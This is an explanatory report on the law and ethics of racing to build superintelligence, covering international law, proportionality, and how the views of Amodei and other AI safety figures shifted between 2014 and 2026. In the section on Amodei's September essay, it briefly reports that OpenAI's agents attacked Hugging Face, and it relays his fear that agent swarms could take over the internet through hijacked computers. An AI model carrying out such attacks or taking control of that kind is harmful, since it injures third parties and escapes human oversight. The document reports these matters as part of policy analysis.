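| Self-defence | Only if the rival would probably build superintelligence and could dominate with it | Only if the threat is grave enough to justify endangering bystanders abroad | No: export controls, better security and a verified halt remain |
| Protecting other democracies | Only if they have no safer protection | They may weigh the two dangers differently | No: the racing state could ask them first |
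| Holding back is dangerous too | Only if the rival would build superintelligence anyway | Only if racing lowers the total danger, after counting the rival's reaction | No: a mutual slowdown could reduce both dangers |

In late 2026 the necessity defence is weakest on the question of alternatives, since Trump ruled out a slowdown before the new dialogue had met. A hawk can reply that nobody has to try a hopeless alternative first, but a government that pleads necessity should at least have offered terms it would accept itself.

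Proportionality depends on whose losses count. In the earlier example, a government that thinks Chinese dominance is as bad as loss of control should accept up to a 20% risk of losing control. Someone abroad might expect Chinese dominance, compared with life after an American victory, to be only a fifth as bad as loss of control. Given the same odds, that person should accept a risk of at most 5.6%. If the true risk is 10%, the government's gamble is within its own limit but above this person's, so this person has good reason to refuse it.

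People in Taiwan or Japan may fear Chinese dominance as much as Americans do, and their governments can say so. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled in 1986 that a state may use force in another's defence only if that other state declares that it is under attack and asks for help. Building AI is not a use of force, but by the same principle a country should take an extreme risk on its allies' behalf only if they ask it to. Even then, the allies could not consent for other countries exposed to the risk, such as Kenya.

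The aim also has to be defensive. Katzke and Futerman point out that advocates of racing present it as a way to prevent threats to national survival rather than to expand. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" goes further, because it involves using military superiority to make adversaries give up competing. Self-defence could justify imposing some risk on bystanders to avoid domination, but not additional risk to gain lasting supremacy.

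The claim that holding back is dangerous too is harder to answer. Many people think creating a danger is worse than failing to prevent someone else from creating one, which would count against racing. With so many lives at stake, that distinction probably shouldn't settle the matter. If racing made everyone safer, the farmer would have little reason to object. But the racing state would need to show this, and the evidence on whether China is racing is mixed.

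### The duty to prevent harm abroad

International law limits how far a state may endanger its neighbours. In the Trail Smelter case of 1941, about a Canadian smelter, arbitrators held that no state may let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another state. In 1949 the International Court of Justice stated the principle more broadly, ruling that a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights.

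The court explained this duty in most detail in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which the United Nations circulated to the General Assembly. Several of its findings would matter a great deal if they applied to AI:

- The duty depends on the probability and the severity of harm together, so a small chance of an enormous harm can be enough.
- A state has to regulate private companies as well as its own agencies, and enforce the rules.
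- A state that disregards plausible signs of danger because the science is uncertain fails in its duty of care.
- It has to assess the risk of harmful projects, and sometimes to notify other states and consult them in good faith.
- States with greater capabilities have to take greater care.
- States need not sign treaties, but they have to make good-faith efforts to arrive at some form of collective action.

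By these standards the United States would have the heaviest obligations of any country, and a refusal to discuss limits would be hard to describe as a good-faith effort. The American Society of International Law notes that the court considered the climate duties *erga omnes*, meaning that all states have a common interest in them. A similar rule for AI could let a country object on everyone's behalf without first being harmed itself.

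However, the court was writing about the environment, and its opinion is not binding. The court also relied on the reports of the UN's climate panel as the best available science, and no body has comparable authority on the risk of losing control of AI. AI would be the easier case in one respect, because a few companies in two countries do most of the work that could lead to superintelligence, whereas climate change results from activities in every country.

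Some legal writers already apply the general duty to AI. Just Security writes that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow the development of AI agents on their territory, and to try to prevent harm to people and companies abroad. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes a gradual move towards judging states by the effects of cyber operations and whether they could have foreseen those effects. This approach would matter for loss of control because no state would intend it.

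Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the fullest argument that states must regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. The principle began in environmental law, but treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety have since adopted it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden conclude that it now covers threats to humanity in general.

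They combine this principle with the human right to life, which obliges states to protect people from dangers such as disease and natural disasters. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state can be responsible for significant damage that activities on its territory cause to people elsewhere. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, so, on this argument, their governments have to restrain them.

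Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that other lawyers confine the precautionary principle to the environment. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of law. In cases about the police, the European Court of Human Rights has limited the duty to protect life to a "real and immediate risk" that the authorities knew or should have known about. The risk of extinction from an AI system that nobody has built would be hard to fit into that test.

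Even if courts accepted Druzin and colleagues' whole argument, it would not settle whether a state should race to build superintelligence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised the precautionary principle for forbidding both action and inaction. Here, inaction could lead to a permanent dictatorship, which would also be irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues write that national defence could never justify humanity losing control of AI and dying out. They are right about that outcome, but a government has to weigh its probability against the probability of other outcomes, such as dictatorship. Their argument supports regulation and inspection better than it supports refusing to build superintelligence regardless of what a rival does.

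### When a state's survival is at stake

A racing state would probably rely on the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits threatening or using them. The court answered that using them would generally be unlawful, but that it could not decide whether a state could lawfully do so in an extreme case of self-defence "in which its very survival would be at stake". The judges split seven to seven on this passage, and the president's casting vote decided it, according to a UN summary of the opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*.

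The court left open whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake, and this exception may be most of what matters in practice. The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) argues that, if the weapons are lawful at all, necessity and proportionality would suggest that a state may use them only in that case.

The court also said that environmental treaties could not have been meant to take away a state's right of self-defence. This gives a government a weak analogy for arguing that a duty to prevent AI disasters cannot oblige it to let a rival destroy it. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a rival's research programme is not an armed attack. A state can also own nuclear weapons for decades without using them, whereas a misaligned superintelligence could be dangerous as soon as somebody builds it, so the state would have to plead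 self-defence while it was still at peace.

The opinion also contains a principle that favours countries outside the race. The judges referred to the fundamental right of "every State" to survival, and losing control of AI could end them all. Nauru had argued in related proceedings that neutrality protects a country from the effects of weapons used elsewhere. The court agreed that neutrality applies to all international armed conflicts, whatever the weapon, but did not decide whether it forbids nuclear weapons altogether. Countries outside the rivalry between the United States and China could make Nauru's argument about AI with at least as much force.

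The International Court of Justice held that the right to life still applies in wartime, but that the law of war then determines which killings are arbitrary. A state developing AI in peacetime could not rely on those more permissive rules.

A state that had broken its duty to prevent harm might plead necessity, which is a separate defence from self-defence. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allow this defence only if the act is the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of other states or of the international community. A state that helped to create the emergency cannot use the defence, so a country that had started a race, or had refused to discuss stopping one, would probably fail on that ground alone.

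The 1996 opinion also bears on proposals to deter racing by threatening sabotage. The court held that a state may not threaten to use force where doing so would be unlawful. A threat to bomb a rival's data centre before any armed attack is therefore legally doubtful, even if it is meant to prevent a disaster.

### States outside the race

Other governments have expressed concern about extinction but have done little to address it in law. Druzin and colleagues report that Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing this risk should be a global priority. The European Union's AI Act requires a way to switch certain systems off, and the Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Neither directly addresses the possibility that AI could cause human extinction.

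The UN Security Council heard a briefing on AI in September 2026. Smaller countries can object at such meetings, but the United States and China can each veto any resolution, so the Council cannot restrain either of them without its consent.

Neither has a veto in the General Assembly, which requested the court's opinions on nuclear weapons and climate change and could request one on AI. Small island states have shown that this route can produce results but can take decades. In 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador said they could not wait for conclusive evidence of climate change because "the proof, we fear, will kill us." The court gave its opinion on climate change in 2025.

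Middle powers, countries with some economic weight but no chance of building superintelligence first, could act sooner. *Treaty-Following AI* raises the possibility that they could set conditions for access to their markets. A group including the European Union, Japan and India might require foreign developers to admit inspectors before selling there. This would put much more pressure on companies that need customers than on a secret government project. Some middle powers also control essential supplies, such as the Dutch machines for making advanced chips, and could threaten to withhold them. But many depend on American military protection and would hesitate to do so.

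Other countries don't all want the same thing. A government that fears Chinese power may welcome an American lead, and a poor country's government may worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about losing control of it.

### What would make the risk legitimate

Consultation is the least demanding answer, and the climate opinion already requires it for some dangerous activities. The racing state would tell other states its plans and its estimate of the danger, and consider their objections. But it could still proceed over those objections. It might also be reluctant to disclose much, because useful information could help its rival.

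Sharing the benefits of advanced AI with other countries would meet Hansson's condition that the risk should work to people's advantage. The winning state would have to bind itself to sharing them before it became strong enough to ignore its promise, for instance by giving other countries shares in AI companies now. Even then, a share of the profits is worth nothing to people killed by misaligned AI, so it could justify only a small risk.

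Shared control comes closest to consent. If every country had a veto, probably nobody would build superintelligence for a long time, which some would consider the right result. Requiring only a large majority would be more practical, but many of the voting governments would not represent their own people. Hawks would also object to giving China a say in an American project. Letting only democracies vote would still leave out most of the world's people. MIRI's draft treaty would also exclude most of the world at first, because it would put only the United States and China in charge.

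Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025, with tens of thousands of signatures, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Because the risk falls on everyone, that public would have to include people outside the countries developing superintelligence. Children and people not yet born cannot consent, so even worldwide approval would justify a smaller risk than voters might accept for themselves.

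The other three arrangements depend on independent inspection, though inspection alone gives outsiders no power to refuse the risk. Nobody can usefully consent to a risk, or bargain over it, if the only estimate comes from the government that wants to take it. Inspectors from countries outside the race could examine the test results and the plans for stopping a dangerous system, and report whether the claimed level of risk was believable. They might leak secrets, and they could not measure the risk precisely. But a state that says it is racing for the sake of other democracies could begin by letting experts from those democracies inspect its work.

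## How AI safety thinkers' views on racing changed, 2014 to 2026

People who worried about AI safety once broadly agreed that superintelligence should serve everyone, whoever built it. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the common good principle in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the subject to a wide public. He thought a race would make the principle harder to follow because close rivals might fight and would skimp on safety, as in the model he had published with Armstrong and Shulman in 2013. If they collaborated, they would have less reason to hurry and could share ideas about controlling the technology.

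In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that the first project to build superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, and that a project far ahead of the rest could take precautions without losing its lead. Both sides of today's debate over racing can find support in the book. But the competitors he discussed were mostly unnamed "projects", and rivalry between democracies and dictatorships played little part in his argument.

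### When opposing a race was easy

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark co-founded, brought AI researchers to Asilomar in California to agree on principles for their field. The organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Under one, teams should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". Another closely follows Bostrom's common good principle, with the addition that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Participants gave up little by agreeing to this in 2017, because nobody there was close to building superintelligence and the principles don't cover what a careful team should do if another refuses to cooperate.

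OpenAI tried to fill that gap in its Charter of April 2018, when Amodei still worked there. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. OpenAI would judge whether the rival's values were good enough, and it would probably have rejected a Chinese project. In late 2026 OpenAI was still competing hard with Anthropic.

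OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a careful rival that was ahead, whereas Anthropic promised in its 2026 policy to delay if it was clearly ahead itself. Neither promise covers the current situation, in which the companies are in a close race and distrust each other.

In early 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about race rhetoric at a conference on AI and ethics. China had published its plan to lead in AI the previous summer, and Vladimir Putin had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The two researchers distinguished the danger of talking about a race from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They argued that talk alone could do harm by turning AI into a security contest, in which people stop asking what the technology is for. They wanted researchers to challenge such language and describe AI as a shared project instead.

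### The case for slowing down

Few of these people proposed slowing AI down. Katja Grace of AI Impacts took up the idea in her essay "Let's think about slowing down AI", published in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. She thought her colleagues had dismissed it too quickly, either as impossible or as hostile to the people building AI. She argued that societies had held back other valuable technologies, such as nuclear power and some kinds of genetic engineering, over smaller dangers. She also used simple game theory models to show that racing is not always the best response to a rival who races. If uncontrolled AI would destroy whoever builds it, whether to race depends on how much safer one's own project is than the rival's and how much danger the extra speed adds.

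In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race". It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but the laboratories did not pause. The letter did not mention China, though a pause by all the main developers would soon have had to include Chinese companies.

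Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement committed them to no specific action. From then on, leading developers and their critics publicly agreed that the danger was real but disagreed about whether to slow down.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific agreement and public support. It went further than the pause letter because it set no end date. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, and they were a wider range of people than had signed any earlier text on the subject. However, the statement does not bind its signatories, and Yao and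 Zhang do not represent the Chinese government.

### The case for a democratic lead

Others accepted the danger and concluded that authoritarian states must not catch up. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, published "Chips for Peace" in Lawfare in July 2024, a month after Aschenbrenner's much more urgent *Situational Awareness*. He took the name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would make three commitments:

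1. to regulate their own frontier developers for the sake of public safety
2. to share the benefits of safe AI widely, including with countries that could not build it
3. to stop countries outside the group from undercutting the first two, mainly by controlling the supply of chips

The third commitment makes the first practical. Opponents of regulation say that it would let China overtake the United States, but a Chinese developer without advanced chips could not easily take advantage of American caution. O'Keefe's plan therefore depends on a lead but does not require anyone to speed up AI development, and a safety advocate could support it for that reason alone.

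In October 2024, Amodei proposed his "entente" strategy. On 6 January 2025, in a newspaper article he co-wrote, Amodei (2025) urged the incoming Trump administration to secure a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world, with strong export controls. He did not treat the Chinese threat as a reason to avoid regulation, and in a later statement on American leadership in AI he rejected the claim that a state law regulating the largest developers would give China the lead. He said the real risk was selling China chips it could not make.

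### Amodei's essays of 2026

Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" on 26 January 2026. He disputes that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but calls it a real risk. He thinks extreme demands in 2023 provoked a backlash, and he wants limited rules until there is stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considered the essay's remedies more worth reading than its warnings.

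He also argues in the January essay that nobody can stop AI or slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would keep developing it. He allows one exception, which he had described to ChinaTalk a year earlier. If democracies deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, they can use some of the resulting lead to develop AI more carefully.

By June Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, at least for cyberattacks. *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the dangers that Claude Mythos revealed as proof that AI models matter strategically. He wants rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block a release. But he doesn't propose slowing development. He also thinks a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines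 from the Second World War, so he wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips internally and denies them to adversaries. He hopes the whole world will eventually join.

Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported on 16 July that Anthropic wanted tighter export controls because Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap by copying American models. In contrast, employees of leading AI companies published a letter that month, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an "international effort" to "deliberately pace" AI. More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a hostile opinion piece.

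The employees' letter differs from earlier ones because many of its signatories build the systems they want to slow down. Dossier objects that the letter doesn't acknowledge China's place at the frontier, and that nobody could check whether China was keeping to an agreement. It compares such an agreement to the Paris climate accord, under which, it says, the United States made immediate sacrifices while China merely bought time. The comparison would be fair if the signatories wanted the United States to slow down first and trust China to follow, but an "international effort" could also mean that neither country slows down until inspectors can check both.

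On 12 September Amodei adopted the letter's phrase. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of position: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He therefore wants companies to improve their models more slowly, but not to stop training.

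He still thinks that calls to pause in 2023 "made little sense". Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment was like doing psychology on bacteria. He writes that today's models are very useful for such research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

That is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but it leaves out other uses of the time. In his June essay, Amodei had complained that Congress can take several years to act while AI advances rapidly, and that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. A pause in 2023 would have given governments some of those years. Inspectors could also have started registering chips without waiting for better models.

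### China in the September essay

Amodei's September essay argues for both slowing AI down and keeping a lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his view that democracies can slow AI only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he also wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" by withholding advanced chips and acting against smuggling and unauthorised distillation. His third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, with careful checks on compliance.

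These aims are in tension. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", but ChinaTalk estimates that China is only six or seven months behind, or 13 to 14 months if it couldn't follow American work closely. If American progress slowed, Chinese developers would have fewer new models and methods to follow, so the lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. Even so, a two-year slowdown would be longer than either estimate of the lead. It would stay within Amodei's own limit only if China's progress also slowed a great deal, through an agreement or because Chinese developers had less to copy.

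Chip controls are now part of the case for slowing down as well as for staying ahead. In 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says people should make current systems safe before building more powerful ones, even if that means slowing down. She argues that China could not keep up without American help, which should reassure people who think the United States cannot risk waiting.

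Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI in general will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey the state that owns it. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks and could dominate democracies militarily even if they avoided those risks. But he also says that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks, which is hard to reconcile with an essay he wrote partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

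| Amodei's text | On slowing down | On China |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article, January 2025 | Urges faster American efforts | Strong export controls, to secure a historic advantage |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", January 2026 | Impossible, except for a modest slowdown that a lead makes affordable | Deny it chips for a few years to create that lead |
| "Policy on the AI Exponential", June 2026 | No slowdown, but the government may block unsafe releases | Deny it chips, and build a coalition that others will want to join |
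| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026 | Slow down now, by no more than the lead | Keep the largest possible lead, and seek an agreement |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", November 2026 | Legal speed limits, so that AI does not build its successors unchecked | Keep the controls, and continue talks |

In all five, he wants to deny China advanced chips. His view of slowing down changes much more, though the idea of using a lead to take more care predates all the 2026 essays. In September he decided it was time to start using the lead that way.

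In November Amodei clarified that by "Race to the Top" he means setting an example for other companies, not hurrying to build a safe system before someone else builds an unsafe one. He therefore differs from people who defend racing on the grounds that someone careless would otherwise get there first, although he still says authoritarian states must not build AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

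### Replies from other leaders

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the September essay. Altman also committed OpenAI to admitting independent evaluators. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he named two main risks, loss of control and the concentration of power in one person or company. Authoritarian dominance and an American company that nobody could restrain would both be extreme cases of the second risk.

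Trump rejected demands for a slowdown. He said that "whoever wins AI wins" and called the demands a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Chinese officials and newspapers objected to the essay for the opposite reason. WYSO quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who condemned "fearmongering" and a Global Times editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Amodei's essay mentioned the Cold War talks on limiting strategic arms. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci says it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being called authoritarian and a grave danger. But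 negotiators have worked with declared enemies before, including in those talks. The chip controls are probably a bigger obstacle than the essay's language, because they affect what China can build.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, replied a day after the essay appeared. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that he feels forced to join a "cruel arms race", since other companies would build the same models if he stopped. He especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, which he compares to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Commenters on Chinese technology forums mostly supported him. American racers make the same argument about China, including the wartime analogy, and Liu is as sure as they are that his own side is the one to trust.

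### Changed minds and changed membership

Different people wrote these texts, so the sequence from opposing racing to embracing it and then having second thoughts does not show one group changing its mind. Cave, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Grace did not become advocates of racing. Aschenbrenner was still at school when Bostrom's book came out, and Anthropic did not exist at the time of the Asilomar meeting. Much of the apparent change between 2018 and 2024 came from newcomers, many of whom worked for AI companies or had experience in law and government.

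Few people have left enough dated statements to show a change of mind. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that he had not signed the pause letter because China would not stop if America did. In 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The two texts ask for different things, so he may not have changed his mind, but his concern about China evidently did not keep him from signing the second. Musk signed the pause letter in 2023 and founded xAI the same year, so his signature did not reliably indicate what he would do.

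Bostrom is harder to classify. In a working paper of early 2026, he asked when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people already alive counted. On many assumptions, his answer was to move quickly until it was within reach, then pause briefly before using it. This may not be a retreat from the caution of his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. The paper deliberately leaves out future generations, who mattered most in the book, and he had already pointed out there that people then alive had a selfish reason to want superintelligence soon.

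Open letters cannot establish how opinion in the field has changed, because people choose whether to sign and the demands differ from letter to letter. Measuring the change would require asking the same people the same question about racing every few years, and nobody appears to have done this.

### Why views changed

Shorter timelines partly explain the change in the field as a whole. In 2014 Bostrom cited surveys in which the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040, so there was little point in arguing over a six-month delay. But expecting AI soon makes both sides feel more urgency, so it does not explain why they split. It explains Amodei's change even less well, because his forecast hardly moved while his policy changed. In January 2025 he expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most of science and engineering by 2027, and in both January and June 2026 he still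 thought such AI could be a year or two away.

Chinese progress is also an explanation that fits the dates poorly. O'Keefe's proposal, Amodei's entente and Amodei's newspaper article all came before DeepSeek's R1 alarmed American investors in January 2025, the article by three weeks. Commentators have also explained the September essay in opposite ways. China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, saw the essay as a response to Chinese competition, while Alberto thinks Amodei can propose a slowdown because China is so far behind.

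Commercial interest is a more serious explanation. Transformer traces the use of China as an argument against regulation to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. As the leader, Anthropic had an obvious interest in rules that would preserve its position.

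Self-interest explains some of Amodei's views better than others. He has supported chip controls throughout. These controls and measures against distillation would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so this part of his policy fits both his self-interest and his stated reasons. Self-interest explains the call to slow down less well. Altman agreed to it although OpenAI was behind, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November without waiting for a law that would bind its rivals. Karpf's main objection still applies even if Amodei is sincere, because Karpf doubts that companies should be allowed to regulate themselves at all.

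The incidents of 2026 fit the timing of Amodei's change best. He had told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that compelling evidence of danger could change the case for a pause, and in January 2026 he again made stronger measures conditional on evidence. In September he cited the attack on Hugging Face and the faster pace of AI development as that evidence. His change of mind is more credible because he had announced the conditions for it beforehand, but he chose those conditions himself and left them vague enough that he could decide when they had been met.

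The attack explains the employees' letter less well, because the letter appeared in the same month, before METR had published its investigation. The attack also had little effect on people who started from a different view of the race. Grace and those who signed the pause letter had wanted to slow down years earlier, and Trump heard about the attack but still saw a slowdown mainly as a way for China to win.

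## What China hawks and AI safety advocates disagree about

China hawks and AI safety advocates disagree less about particular policies than their opposing general statements suggest. On one of the four policies below, both camps are divided internally.

| Policy | China hawks | AI safety advocates | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Divided between tightening them and selling more | Mostly in favour, though some fear they provoke a race | Whether chips or customers decide the contest |
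| Domestic safety rules | Few rules, or voluntary ones | Compulsory testing and disclosure | How much of the lead the rules would cost |
| A pause by the United States alone | Against | Few want a full stop, but some want to slow down within the lead | Whether the danger is worth losing any of the lead |
| A mutual slowdown | Mostly doubtful | In favour | Whether China would comply |

### Chip export controls

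Amodei and some of the most powerful people in the Trump administration want tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Treasury and the State Department helped draft the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres. According to CNA, companies headquartered outside the United States need a licence under that rule to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil.

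Scott Alexander, who takes misalignment seriously, argued in Astral Codex Ten in November 2025 that chip controls matter far more to the American lead than safety rules do. He cites Institute for Progress projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington let Nvidia sell China one of its best-value chips, the ratio would fall to about two.

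Some people who often talk about beating China oppose the controls. Alexander names David Sacks, who fought safety regulation on the grounds that it would make the US lose the race, while working to loosen chip controls. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from the advisory firm American Global Strategies, calls China a dangerous adversary but argues that controls on general-purpose AI technology "may already have outlived their usefulness". The firm, which draws on former senior officials, would keep controls only on a few key parts of the supply chain. It expects the country that innovates and wins customers fastest to win the contest, and it thinks broad controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers.

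Trump has moved between these positions. He authorised sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in late 2025, but not of more advanced chips, according to Hindustan Times' *US Treasury Secretary questions whether Nvidia used shell companies*. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell them. Not all of those sales went through, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent as saying "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Trump has suggested allowing sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best.

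Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* quotes a Chinese expert who says Chinese companies can already replace some foreign chips with domestic ones. But another expert in the article thinks existing Nvidia chips will sustain current operations for only 6 to 12 months, and that training the next flagship models will be harder. If he is right, the controls most hinder the work that could lead to superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls were slowing Chinese progress within weeks, though that is too soon to show a lasting effect. The columnist would rather cultivate long-term American leadership than exploit every temporary advantage, and he adds that renting chips abroad had drawn Chinese developers away from China's own chip factories.

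Some safety advocates object that export controls are openly hostile and could start the race they are meant to win. There is some evidence of retaliation. When the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China responded a month later with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both governments then shelved the measures. But restricting minerals is different from starting a state project to build superintelligence. The objection is more convincing when applied to diplomacy, because a government under new restrictions has less reason to trust an offer to slow down together.

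Attitudes to export controls depend less on fear of China than on what people think the AI race is about. People who expect superintelligence within years want to deny China the chips to train it, while those who expect decades of commercial competition worry more about losing customers.

### Domestic safety rules

Hawks who oppose regulation usually argue that the American lead is too small to risk. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that Sacks estimated the lead at six to nine months in June and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation. American Global Strategies wants a five-to-ten-year pause on conflicting state rules, with a federal framework in their place.

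Alexander estimated the cost of the main safety laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as he describes them, make the largest developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and report serious problems to the government. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do such tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and supposes that a company might pay $25 million for similar work. He expects training GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total nearer 1%. He adds another 1% for outside audits and devices that verify where chips are, which he expects to be demanded next.

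If costs rose by 2%, an American developer that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. Because each further step in ability requires multiplying computing power, a 2% loss would shorten that lead by only three to six days. A fall from ten times China's computing power to twice as much would shorten it by 8 to 17 months.

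Some of his readers thought the estimate was much too low. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that location checks would mean re-engineering how companies sell chips and run data centres. That may be right, but the checks would also help catch smugglers, so a hawk who supports export controls may want them anyway.

A more serious criticism is that Alexander assessed only the mild demands. Another commenter pointed out that safety advocates often propose limiting training runs to the computing power used for the last set of leading models, and that such a cap restricts training more as companies install more chips. Suppose China's largest training run uses a tenth as much computing power as America's, and China's amount quadruples every year. If the United States capped its training runs at today's level, China would match them in about 20 months.

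In the same discussion, a defender of the estimate distinguished "light" rules, which a country can sensibly adopt alone, from "heavy" ones, which make little sense without an international agreement. This is a fair reply as long as advocates keep the two separate. But Alexander acknowledges that activists start with small demands and then make larger ones, and within a year Amodei was asking for legal speed limits on American companies. Alexander's estimate is a good reply to anyone who thought the laws of 2025 would make America lose the race, but not to hawks who object to the proposals of late 2026.

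He also thinks some safety rules could strengthen the American position. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased models, and the security that keeps an AI from escaping also makes it harder for Chinese spies to break in. Preventing a small accident now might also spare the industry a panicked overreaction later. He worries more about laws such as Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, which burden the schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI. China hopes to win by using AI more widely, so he thinks hawks should worry about those laws first.

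### A pause by the United States alone

Few safety advocates ask the United States to stop developing advanced AI on its own. PauseAI, a campaign group that Alexander calls the most extreme on this question, mainly wants an international pause under a treaty that China signs. Amodei's September essay did not ask for a halt, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* notes.

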